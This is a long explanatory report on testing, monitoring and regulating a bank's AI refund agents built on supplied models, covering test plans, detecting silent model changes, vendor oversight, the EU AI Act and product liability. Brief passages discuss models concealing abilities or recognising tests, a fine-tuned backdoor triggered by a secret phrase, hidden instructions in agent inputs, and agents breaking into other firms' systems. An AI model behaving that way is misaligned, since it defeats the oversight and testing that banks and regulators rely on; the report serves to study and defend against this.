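An interface with fixed fields like this is called a *typed interface*. It can also preserve distinctions that a summary might lose. If separate fields record what the customer says and what the ledger confirms, a sorting agent is less likely to present a suspected double charge as a proven one. Software can check that a field contains an amount, but it usually can't check that the amount is right.

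Rules about sharing information need enforcement because agents often break them. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found an average compliance score of only 0.45 for information flow between agents. In every harness it examined, more than half of the agents committed at least one violation.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that enforcement works. Their monitor lists which parts of the harness might interact and checks any action involving a listed combination before it takes effect. On the banking tasks, this cut the 22 unsafe pairs to two, while checking about a third of the actions and adding 33 seconds to each task. Checking every action left one unsafe pair but took 104 seconds. Retesting the whole harness after each update, without the monitor, left six. One likely reason is that a test reveals only the interactions that occur in it, so the bank needs enforced limits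 as well as tests of the complete system.

### A test plan for the refund pipeline

In the bank's new pipeline, the fraud model gives each complaint a score from 0 to 100, and anything above 80 goes to staff. The refund agent decides the rest and holds each refund overnight, as before. It also tells the email agent what kind of letter to send.

Suppose the refund agent approves $35 on Monday afternoon, and the email agent tells the customer that the bank has refunded the fee. On Tuesday morning, the refund agent rechecks the account, sees that a branch had already paid the customer, and cancels the refund. The refund agent was right to check again, and the email agent accurately reported what it had been told, but the customer still has an email promising money that won't arrive. Neither agent's own tests would reveal this, because the fault is in the timing between them.

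The fraud score could bias the refund agent in a way that is harder to notice. The bank wants the score used only to decide who handles a complaint. But a refund agent that receives a score of 75 may treat a customer's claim as doubtful even when the ledger clearly shows a double charge. The later agents in the loan experiment may have deferred to earlier ones in a similar way. The simplest fix is to hide the score from the refund agent and let software route the complaints.

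The plan below covers problems like these. The thresholds are illustrative, and every test uses the real configuration with simulated payments and email.

| What the bank tests | How | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Send scores that are missing, out of range, or on a scale of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 | Software sends every such case to staff |
| Influence of the score | Run 300 complaints twice, with scores of 5 and 75 | The refund decision changes for at most three |
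| Disclosure | Put invented account numbers and fraud notes in 1,000 cases | None appears in an outgoing email |
| Timing | Cancel 200 refunds during the overnight hold | No customer has received a letter saying that the bank paid |
| Outages | Switch off each part halfway through a case | No payment or letter goes out, and staff receive the case |
| Repeated contact | Let simulated customers reply up to ten times in 200 cases | Nobody receives a second refund of the same fee |
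| Complete outcome | Run 1,000 past complaints from arrival to letter | At most 20 end with a wrong decision, payment or letter |

The test of repeated contact is meant to catch failures that take time to develop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running the assembled system in a controlled environment for many rounds, since tests based on a single question and answer generally can't find them. At the bank, an automatic letter might prompt a reply, which the pipeline would treat as a new complaint and answer with another letter.

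The disclosure test is easy to automate but easy to defeat. A search for an exact account number will miss one that the email agent has spelled out in words. This is another reason to prefer an interface that never gives the agent the number.

The last test is stricter than the parts' own guarantees. By the simple bound used earlier, the refund agent handles at least 98.8% of complaints correctly, within its stated assumptions. Say that the fraud model routes 99% correctly and the email agent gets 99.5% of letters right. The pipeline is then sure to handle only

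0.988 + 0.99 + 0.995 − 2 = 0.973

or 97.3% of complaints correctly. A pipeline with exactly that success rate would pass the last test only about one time in ten. To pass reliably, the parts have to do better than they promised, or their errors have to overlap.

When a complete run fails, the bank needs to know whether the connection caused it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on multi-agent security, warns that a failure seen in a group may not depend on interaction, since one agent might have failed the same way alone. To check, the vendor can repeat the run, replacing one part at a time with prepared, correct output. If the refund agent still misjudges the complaint when given a correct score and complete records, the fault lies in the agent or its model.

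Testing combinations is manageable with three parts, which form three pairs and one group of three. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and PwC reports that validating a single risk model at a financial institution typically takes one to three months. The bank therefore has good reason to keep its pipelines short and block connections it doesn't need. It must also still test each part individually, because 1,000 complete runs will usually miss a one-in-10,000 defect in the refund agent's model.

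## Checking a supplier's model before and after approval

The bank can't look inside the refund agent's model for a rare defect, because the model runs on the laboratory's computers under a contract that the vendor signed. Bank regulators have dealt with a milder version of this problem for years. Banks buy some statistical models from firms that keep the formulas secret, and regulators still expect the banks to check whether those models work.

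### What regulators expect of a buyer

In the short final section of SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies apply the same principles to vendors' models as to a bank's own, though they acknowledge that the bank may not get the same access to code, data or methodology. They say the bank, or an outside firm, should validate the product and understand its design, development data and performance. The bank should then keep comparing the product's outputs with actual outcomes. If the vendor customised the product, the bank should also document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

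SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but this section is useful to a bank that applies the guidance voluntarily. The refund agent's system prompt is an adjustment of this kind. If it tells the model to refuse complaints about fees more than a year old, somebody at the bank should know why and should have tested how the model handles a fee charged 364 days ago. The section is weakest on development data, because the agencies want the bank to understand data that they admit it may never see, and they don't explain what the bank should do if it can't see the data.

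The 2023 interagency guidance on third-party relationships, published in the Federal Register, gives more practical advice for a bank that can't get the information it wants. The bank should record what is missing, assess the risk that leaves, and consider how to reduce it. It could find other information, add controls or monitoring, or use a different supplier. Previous experience with a supplier is not enough by itself, so the vendor's good record with the bank's appointment-booking software would be little evidence of how well its model handles refunds.

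The guidance affects the laboratory mostly through the vendor. The bank should examine how the vendor chooses and oversees its subcontractors, and whether it depends on a single one for several activities. The contract can require the vendor to give notice before using a new subcontractor, get the bank's consent, and pass on audit results. It can also provide for independent audits of relevant subcontractors. But a clause that lets the bank audit the laboratory works only if the vendor's own contract with the laboratory contains a matching one.

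The 2023 guidance also suggests avoiding performance measures that reward speed or volume regardless of accuracy. If the bank pays the vendor of a complaints agent for each complaint closed, the vendor earns as much from a wrongful refusal as from a correct refund. A further suggestion is to monitor the number and nature of customer complaints, which here would mean complaints about how the agent handled complaints. These are one of the few outside signs of wrongful refusals.

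In its 2026 framework, the OCC lists third-party and vendor risk under assurance, alongside testing, documentation and internal audit. This makes sense because a bank depends on its suppliers for evidence as well as software. Morrison Foerster lists reliance on third-party or continuously updated models among the reasons a bank may have to adapt its model risk work. That reliance could justify less checking, because the bank can't see inside the model, or more, because the model keeps changing. More checking is safer for an agent that pays refunds without approval.

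Four agencies may soon replace the 2023 guidance. They proposed a shorter version in September 2026 and have extended the comment deadline to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal leaves out the lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring. Under the proposal, a bank may decide that other factors make up for information a supplier can't share, and examiners would give weight to the bank's reasonable judgement.

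The proposal focuses mostly on "higher-risk" relationships, where a disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of the law or material financial harm. This definition suits a payment processor that might go offline better than it suits the refund agent, whose most likely failure is to keep running and turn away customers whom the bank owes money. Neither version is binding, so the bank can keep using the 2023 lists whatever the agencies decide.

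### Dividing one control among three firms

The regulators leave the bank to work out which firm should do what. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tries to settle this in its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for AI. The matrix states each control once and gives separate guidelines to the different kinds of firm in the chain, including model providers (the laboratory in the refund example), application providers (the vendor) and customers (the bank). The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers the laboratory's responsibilities.

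One control, output validation, requires a firm to validate, filter, modify or block outputs as necessary to deal with attacks, failures and unwanted behaviour, in line with its policies and the law. At a laboratory, the auditor checks for technical controls on unsafe outputs and on "excessive agency", which means a system having more power to act than its task requires. The auditor also checks that the laboratory runs red-team exercises and makes improvements based on the findings.

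The same control could work like this for the refund agent:

| Firm | What it checks in an output | Evidence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Whether the text or tool request is harmful under the laboratory's policies | Red-team findings and the resulting fixes | A polite, well-formed request to refund $5,000 |
| Vendor | Whether the request names a real fee on the right account that nobody has refunded yet | The code, and tests with faulty requests | A refund of a fee that the customer really owed |
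| Bank | Whether the payment is within the $200 ceiling and the daily cap | Payment settings, and attempts to exceed them | A wrong decision about a $35 fee |

The laboratory can reasonably let the $5,000 request through, because it doesn't know about the bank's ceiling and another customer's agent might have good reason to refund that amount. The vendor therefore can't use the laboratory's audit as evidence that it validates outputs itself. Even if all three firms pass, the model can still misjudge a disputed fee.

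The matrix also calls for independent assessments at least once a year, and auditors should confirm that these cover the laboratory's training environments and data pipelines. Under the guidelines, auditors mostly check whether the laboratory has a suitable process and follows it, so a laboratory could do well and still supply a model that misreads dates. The requirement that a laboratory document what changed between versions is more useful to the bank, because neither the vendor nor the bank can reconstruct those changes alone.

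### Agreeing with a supplier without trusting its evidence

Laboratories also publish their own arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The section is a claim tree with eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the second claim partly with its experience of earlier models and partly with tests of the current ones. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

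Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

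An assessor can consistently agree that a model's risk is fairly low and think that the laboratory's tests hardly matter. Suppose the assessor believes, for reasons unrelated to the tests, that there is a 5% chance the model will cause serious harm. The tests would pass every safe model, but also 90% of the dangerous ones, so a pass lowers the assessor's estimate only to 4.5%. If the tests passed only 10% of dangerous models, a pass would lower the estimate to 0.5%.

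The reason for agreement determines how long the agreement lasts. Evidence that a model is well aligned might carry over to a somewhat more capable successor, but evidence that it isn't capable enough to do much damage gets weaker with every upgrade. The bank could also misread a trial of its own agent. If employees approved every refund during the trial, the absence of harm is poor evidence for letting the agent pay refunds alone.

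A review's value also depends on the terms of the reviewer's access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic let such a critical review be published, which is reassuring in this case, but when suppliers can veto reviews, buyers can't know how many unfavourable ones were blocked.

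METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The subject was different from October's, so we can't attribute the sharper finding to better access alone.

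An assessor may see evidence that the buyer can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR provides a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. That trust matters more because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

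None of these reviews covers bank fees, so the bank can't use them to support the 99% figure. They are more useful for the remaining worry that the model might have a hidden defect or behave differently when tested. A bank that relies on a review for this should find out which version the assessor examined, what the assessor saw, who could block publication, and whether the assessor accepted the supplier's reasons or only its conclusion.

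### Four ways a model can change after approval

An approval applies to one version of the model, and that version may not stay in use for long. In the simplest case, an *announced upgrade*, the laboratory releases a new version but keeps the old one available, and the vendor decides when to switch. If the vendor's software calls a dated version, it keeps using that version until the vendor has tested the new one.

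A *retirement* removes that choice, because once the laboratory stops serving the approved version, the vendor must use another model or switch the agent off. The vendor must also compare the old version with its replacement before the retirement date, because it can't run the old version on new complaints afterward.

A *silent update* changes a model's behaviour without changing its name. This may happen because the vendor used a name that always points to the newest version. Even under a dated name, the firm that runs the model might alter a safety filter, a default setting or the serving software, and a bug in that software could also change the model's behaviour.

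*Substitution* happens when a hosting service runs something other than what the customer ordered. This is mainly a concern with openly available models, which many competing services host. A service can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. If each weight takes 4 bits instead of 16, the model needs about a quarter of the memory, but its answers change slightly. A service could also send some requests to a cheaper model.

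The contract is the bank's first protection against unannounced changes to the model. The 2023 guidance suggests requiring notice of significant strategic or operational changes, such as mergers, new subcontractors and departures of key staff. A vendor could reasonably think this doesn't include a new model version, so the contract should list the changes the bank cares about: the version, its retirement date, the hosting service, the precision of the weights, the default settings and any filters. But a vendor can only report changes it knows about, and a dishonest one won't report swapping in a different model.

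### Testing whether the interface still serves the same model

The vendor can check for itself whether the model has changed by comparing the model's current answers with those from the day of approval. The same model may word a reply differently each time, so the vendor has to compare two collections of answers. A two-sample test assesses whether both could plausibly have come from the same source.

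1. Before approval, the vendor writes a set of prompts to which the model gives varying answers. It sends each prompt ten times and stores the replies, along with every setting it used.
2. At a later date, it sends the same prompts ten times each with the same settings.
3. It chooses a way to score the similarity of two replies, written k. The simplest gives 1 if they contain the same decision and 0 if they don't.
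4. For each prompt, it calculates the average similarity between two old replies (a and a′), between two new replies (b and b′), and between an old and a new one. It combines them into a distance,

   D = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

   and adds up the distances for all the prompts. If nothing has changed, old replies resemble new ones about as much as they resemble each other, and D is small.
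5. It mixes the old and new replies to each prompt, divides them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the total. It does this thousands of times.
6. If very few of the random divisions give a total as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

For example, one prompt might be a borderline complaint. On the day of approval, the model requested a refund in eight replies out of ten and referred the complaint to staff in the other two. Now it requests a refund in four and refers six. Two old replies drawn at random (with the first put back before the second draw) match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two new ones match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. So

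D = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32

About 17% of random divisions would give a distance at least this large, so one prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed, even though the difference looks big. If five such prompts all shifted in the same way, only about 0.6% of random divisions would give a total distance at least as large. The test therefore needs several prompts for which the model's decision varies between runs. An obvious double charge would not help detect a substitution, because the approved model and a cheap substitute would both request the refund every time.

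The best-known version of this test comes from *Model Equality Testing*, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published in 2024. They compared whole texts, scoring two replies by how many positions contained the same character. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of alterations, so it would catch a typical one about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial interfaces to four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released. These interfaces date from the summer of 2024, so the figure doesn't describe today's market. A mismatch also doesn't prove cheating, because an honest service could quantise a model or set it up differently.

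Later research has been less encouraging about text-only tests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues tried several methods against a service that wants to avoid detection. They had difficulty using text-based tests to detect subtle changes such as quantisation, or the substitution of another model for only some requests. Partial substitution is hard to detect because D depends on the square of the difference between the old and new answers. If a service sends 10% of requests to another model, that difference is a tenth of what it would be under complete substitution, so the true distance is only 1% as large and the vendor needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect it.

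Cai and colleagues found that tests work better when they can use the probabilities the model assigned to each word, but many services don't reveal these. They also discuss secure hardware that can sign a statement of which software and model it has loaded. This would give the vendor direct evidence of what is running, if the hosting service agreed to use it. A service could recognise a well-known set of test prompts and send only those to the right model, so the vendor should write its own prompts and mix them in with real complaints.

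The vendor or an assessor can run the original weights of an openly available model and use them as the reference. For the laboratory's private model, the vendor has only stored replies to compare against, so the test can show whether the interface has changed since approval but not whether it served the right model to begin with. The bank's evidence came from testing whatever the interface served at the time, so this limitation matters less than it seems.

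A vendor that tests often also needs a strict threshold. If it runs the test every week and investigates whenever fewer than 5% of random divisions match the result, it will have two or three false alarms a year. With a threshold of 0.1%, it will have about one every 19 years, but it will miss more small changes.

A real alarm shows only that the model's answers have changed, possibly for the better. Still, the two-sample test complements the monthly recheck of 500 decisions, which is slow to reveal a rise in the error rate. The test can detect a change before it has harmed many customers, and nobody has to decide which answers are right.

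### How much to retest

The bank could repeat every test after every change, but it would soon run out of staff time or stop accepting useful upgrades. A better rule is to retest only the branches of the claim tree that depend on whatever changed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* uses a similar sorting for whole deployments. For the model in the refund agent, the rule might look like this:

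| Retesting | When it applies | What the vendor and bank do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | A new version or a different model; less precise weights; a two-sample alarm that nobody can explain | Repeat the whole model specification, then the tests of the complete pipeline |
| Partial | The same version on a new hosting service | Run the two-sample test, then the tests for consistency and hidden instructions |
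| Partial | A new prompt or reasoning setting | Repeat all the tests of the model's decisions, but not the tests of payment limits |
| Partial | New software for the payment ceiling | Try to exceed the ceiling, and keep the evidence about decisions |
| None | A new price, or a new layout for letters that ordinary software fills in | Record the change and the reason for not testing |

If a change fits two rows, the stricter one applies. If nobody knows what changed, the bank should assume the model changed. The evidence for the $200 ceiling remains valid for a new version unless the new model comes with additional tools that might bypass the ceiling.

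The bank can use the 6,000 complaints that staff have already judged for a full retest, but they get older. It can cheaply add new complaints with a *shadow run*, in which the old and new versions both decide the same live complaints, but only the old version's decisions take effect.

Staff then need to read only the complaints on which the versions disagree. Where the versions agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those complaints don't affect the difference in their error counts. Suppose the two versions decide 5,000 complaints and disagree on 60. At five minutes each, staff can read those 60 in five hours, whereas all 5,000 would take more than 400. Suppose they find that the old version was right on 35, the new one on 20, and neither on 5. The new version therefore makes 15 more errors, which raises its error rate by 0.3 percentage points. If the old version was wrong on 0.6% of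 complaints, the new one is wrong on about 0.9%, which is above the 0.67% that the bank's specification allows.

A split as uneven as 35 to 20 would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the bank should extend the run before it rejects the upgrade. It should also check how often the old version's decisions change when it is run twice on the same complaints, since some of the 60 disagreements may be ordinary variation. A shadow run can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the bank still needs its monthly rechecks to find them.

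### When the supplier refuses

A laboratory might decline to share its training data, its internal test results or the details of its filters. The 2023 guidance in the Federal Register recognises that a bank may have little bargaining power. In that case, the bank should decide whether the contract still meets its needs and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, the bank can look for another supplier or do the work itself. Banks can sometimes get better terms by negotiating as a group. They can also pay jointly for an assessment of a model they all use, though each must still work out what the results mean for its own agent.

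How the bank should respond depends on what the laboratory is withholding:

- *Scores on general tasks.* The bank can manage without these if it runs its own tests on fee complaints.
- *The version, or notice of changes.* The two-sample test is a partial substitute, but it may detect a change only after customers have felt the effects. Unless the vendor can get a dated version with a stated retirement date, employees should approve every refund.
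- *Evidence about hidden defects.* The bank has no test of its own to replace this, but it could accept a report from an assessor who has examined the training data or the model's internals. Without one, it should limit the agent to actions it can reverse, and keep the overnight hold and the daily cap.
- *Everything, including permission to test.* The bank should choose another model.

If the vendor ran an openly available model on its own computers, it would hold the file and control every change, which would solve the problems of silent updates and substitution. An assessor could also examine the weights. But the vendor would have to maintain the model, and the bank would still have to test it on complaints, because a fixed model can make the same mistake about fees every day.

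The bank should record its choice, the missing evidence, the substitute for it, who accepted the remaining risk, and when it will ask the laboratory again. For the refund agent, it might record that nobody outside the laboratory has examined the model for planted defects, that no refund can exceed $200, and that total refunds can't exceed $8,000 a day. The head of complaints can reasonably accept that risk. An agent that sends irreversible wire transfers would lack the same evidence but have no comparable limit on losses, so nobody should accept the risk until the laboratory or an independent assessor supplies that evidence.

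## Who is legally responsible for a supplied model

The head of complaints can accept a risk on the bank's behalf, but that doesn't decide which firm is legally responsible if something goes wrong. The law deals separately with what each firm had to do, who must compensate an injured person, and how the firms share the cost. A laboratory might meet every regulatory duty and still supply a model that harms somebody. The bank might then owe compensation, and the vendor might have promised to reimburse the bank.

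Suppose the bank also uses the refund agent for customers in Ireland, where EU law applies. A customer asks for a refund of a €35 fee that the bank wrongly charged her on November 3, a date she writes as 03/11. The model reads this as March 11, finds no fee on that day, and denies the refund. The vendor's software gave the model the right records and the payment limits worked, so the fault is in the model.

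### What the AI Act requires of the laboratory

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems that firms build from them. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains at least one such model and is itself an AI system, so both sets apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls the model and the agent "two distinct regulatory objects", for which different firms may be responsible. In the refund example, the laboratory is the model's provider, the vendor is the agent's provider, and the bank is the agent's deployer.

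The laboratory's main duties are in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the text of the law as of July 2026. The laboratory has to:

- keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the authorities on request
- give information to firms that want to build the model into their own systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

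The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them for large-scale ("systemic") risks, reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models, and can consider their autonomy and use of tools when deciding.

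The vendor benefits most from the duty to inform builders. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum information builders must receive: the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture and size, the format and maximum length of its inputs, its licence, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its data. Some of this is useful. For example, the vendor could learn from the maximum input length that the model can't take in a very long complaint.

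But the list doesn't include test scores, error rates or known failures. The authorities can ask for evaluation results that the vendor has no explicit right to see. If the laboratory's tests showed that its model often misreads dates, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) could find out while the vendor remained unaware.

The vendor can argue that it is owed more information than Annex XII lists, because the annex is only a minimum and Article 53 also requires information that gives builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A laboratory that knew about the date problem and didn't disclose it would have trouble claiming that it had met this standard, although the Act also protects its trade secrets. The laboratory would be in a better position if it had never tested dates, which unfortunately discourages testing.

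A vendor that thinks the laboratory has told it too little can complain to the European Commission using the form published in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The vendor has to identify itself, and some vendors may hesitate to report a supplier they can't easily replace. The bank can't use this channel, which is only for firms that provide a system built on the model.

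### Which rules apply now

The duties start on different dates, and a July 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed some of them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, including fines; the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
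| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The last two dates are the postponed ones. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

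The Commission can now evaluate laboratories' models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

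The first major test may concern the agents that broke into other companies' systems this summer. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

### When the vendor or the bank takes on more duties

The Act's most demanding rules for systems apply only to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts job applications. Nannini and colleagues list customer service agents that process refunds among common agents. They find that these agents trigger transparency and data protection rules, but are high-risk only if they form part of credit or insurance decisions.

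The refund agent therefore probably isn't high-risk. The vendor must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, but the Act sets no accuracy requirement that the refused refund could breach. This is a little surprising, since the agent decides by itself whether people get their money back.

The position would change if the bank reused the agent to decide who gets an overdraft, which is a credit decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

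1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. (A contract can allocate the duties differently.)
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The overdraft agent falls under the third rule. The bank would become its provider and, once the postponed rules apply, would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that system but would have to help the bank. Since July, the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing and validation.

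This is much closer to what an assessor needs than anything in Annex XII. But the vendor can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. Many vendors will presumably include this restriction in their terms, so the bank should check for it before planning any new use.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each firm that supplies a model, tool or other component. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

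This is in tension with Article 53, which exempts providers of most open-source models from writing documentation for builders. A laboratory could release a model for free, owe no one the standard documentation, and still need an agreement with each provider that uses the model in a high-risk system. Thousands of firms might download the model without telling the laboratory.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, identifies more gaps of this kind. A firm that rents a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company but often none with the laboratory. If an agent searches the web while it works, the search company may not even know that its service is part of a high-risk system. Schnurr also worries that vague or excessive duties could lead suppliers to keep their products out of fields like medicine, where AI could do a lot of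 good. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes his paper, so some of its backers would be on the receiving end of these requests.)

A bank can't avoid the rules by dividing a credit decision among several agents. Nugteren reports in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat components that jointly influence a high-risk decision as one system.

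### Changing the model itself

Many vendors fine-tune a model for their task, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. A vendor that does this may become a provider of a new general-purpose model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this depends on whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used for the original training.

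Hardly any vendor will reach that level. Suppose a laboratory used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, so the threshold is 10^25. The vendor fine-tunes the model on the bank's 6,000 judged complaints, going through them three times. If each complaint is about 1,000 tokens long (the word fragments that models process), that makes 18 million tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token:

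6 × 10^11 × 1.8 × 10^7 ≈ 10^19

This is about a millionth of the threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify. A firm whose modification does qualify has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

This spares thousands of small firms from documenting models they didn't build. The weakness is that the amount of computation doesn't show how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. The same fine-tuning could make the model misread dates, or teach it to approve any complaint containing a secret phrase, without making the vendor responsible as a model provider. The Commission allows for case-by-case assessment, and its guidelines aren't binding, so a court could take a stricter view.

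A vendor can also become responsible for a model it did not train or modify. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that a laboratory keeps its duties when others build on its model, unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If it has, the vendor that brings the model into the EU inside its own product can count as the model's provider. The vendor would then have to give the authorities documentation on how the model was trained, which it knows nothing about.

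### Where agents fit poorly

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with "untraceable behavioral drift" can't currently satisfy the AI Act. Drift means that the agent's behaviour changes during use, perhaps because its memory grows or the model behind it changes. Under the Act, a change that the provider didn't foresee and that affects compliance may be a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. Without a way to trace changes, nobody can tell whether the running system is still the one that passed its assessment.

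Their conclusion applies only to untraceable drift. With dated model versions, full logs and regular two-sample tests, a provider could trace much of the refund agent's drift and would know when to reassess the agent.

Nannini and colleagues also argue that a provider's first task is to list everything the agent does: its external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to, and the people it affects. They consider this more important than classifying its architecture. This supports starting with the agent rather than the model, at least for working out which laws apply. But a high-risk agent must also be accurate, and the list can't show whether it is.

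In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, find gaps in the Act in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. On performance, they point out that measuring accuracy requires a clear standard of what is correct, which many ag

tasks lack. This objection is stronger for a dispute over what a branch employee promised than for a duplicate fee.

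Their point about misuse affects the vendor more directly. Only model providers have to address misuse as such, while the builder of a high-risk agent has general cybersecurity duties. The Act requires builders to guard against attacks such as corrupted training data, but it doesn't specifically include instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. The specification for the refund agent's model covers hidden instructions anyway.

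Gardhouse and Oueslati also raise the open question of whether a model provider has any responsibility for harm that arises only when several agents interact. Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, considers this question in terms of incident reporting. The provider of a model with systemic risk reports incidents to the AI Office, while the provider of a high-risk system reports them to a national authority. If both the model and the system contributed to an incident, neither authority receives a full account of it.

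Even the firms may not know whose product failed. Nugteren cites an experiment in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases.

She proposes dividing responsibility according to what each firm can see. The model provider would document how its model interacts with others and disclose which interactions it hasn't tested. The agent's provider and deployer would test the agent in its real setting. This is sensible, but a rule based only on what firms can see would reward firms that don't look for problems, so it also needs a minimum duty to test.

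### Who must compensate an injured person in the EU

Even a clear breach of the AI Act wouldn't by itself entitle the Irish customer to damages. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That leaves the EU with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

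The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. It is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless, and no contract term can remove the victim's right to compensation. The bank could therefore become the manufacturer under the directive if it had the agent made and sold it under its own name, whereas the AI Act's rule on names applies only to high-risk systems.

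But the directive covers only injury, psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the refused customer, who lost only €35, has no claim under it.

The same defect could lead to a different result elsewhere. Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent uses the same model, reads a patient's November 3 appointment as March 11, and cancels it as out of date. The patient misses a treatment and suffers €50,000 of harm. The agent's builder is a manufacturer under the directive. The laboratory is also liable if the builder integrated its model as a component and a defect in the model made the whole agent defective.

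The patient could demand the full €50,000 from either firm, because their liability is joint, and would not have to work out whose fault it was. The firm that paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A builder with money may therefore have to pay first for a laboratory's mistake.

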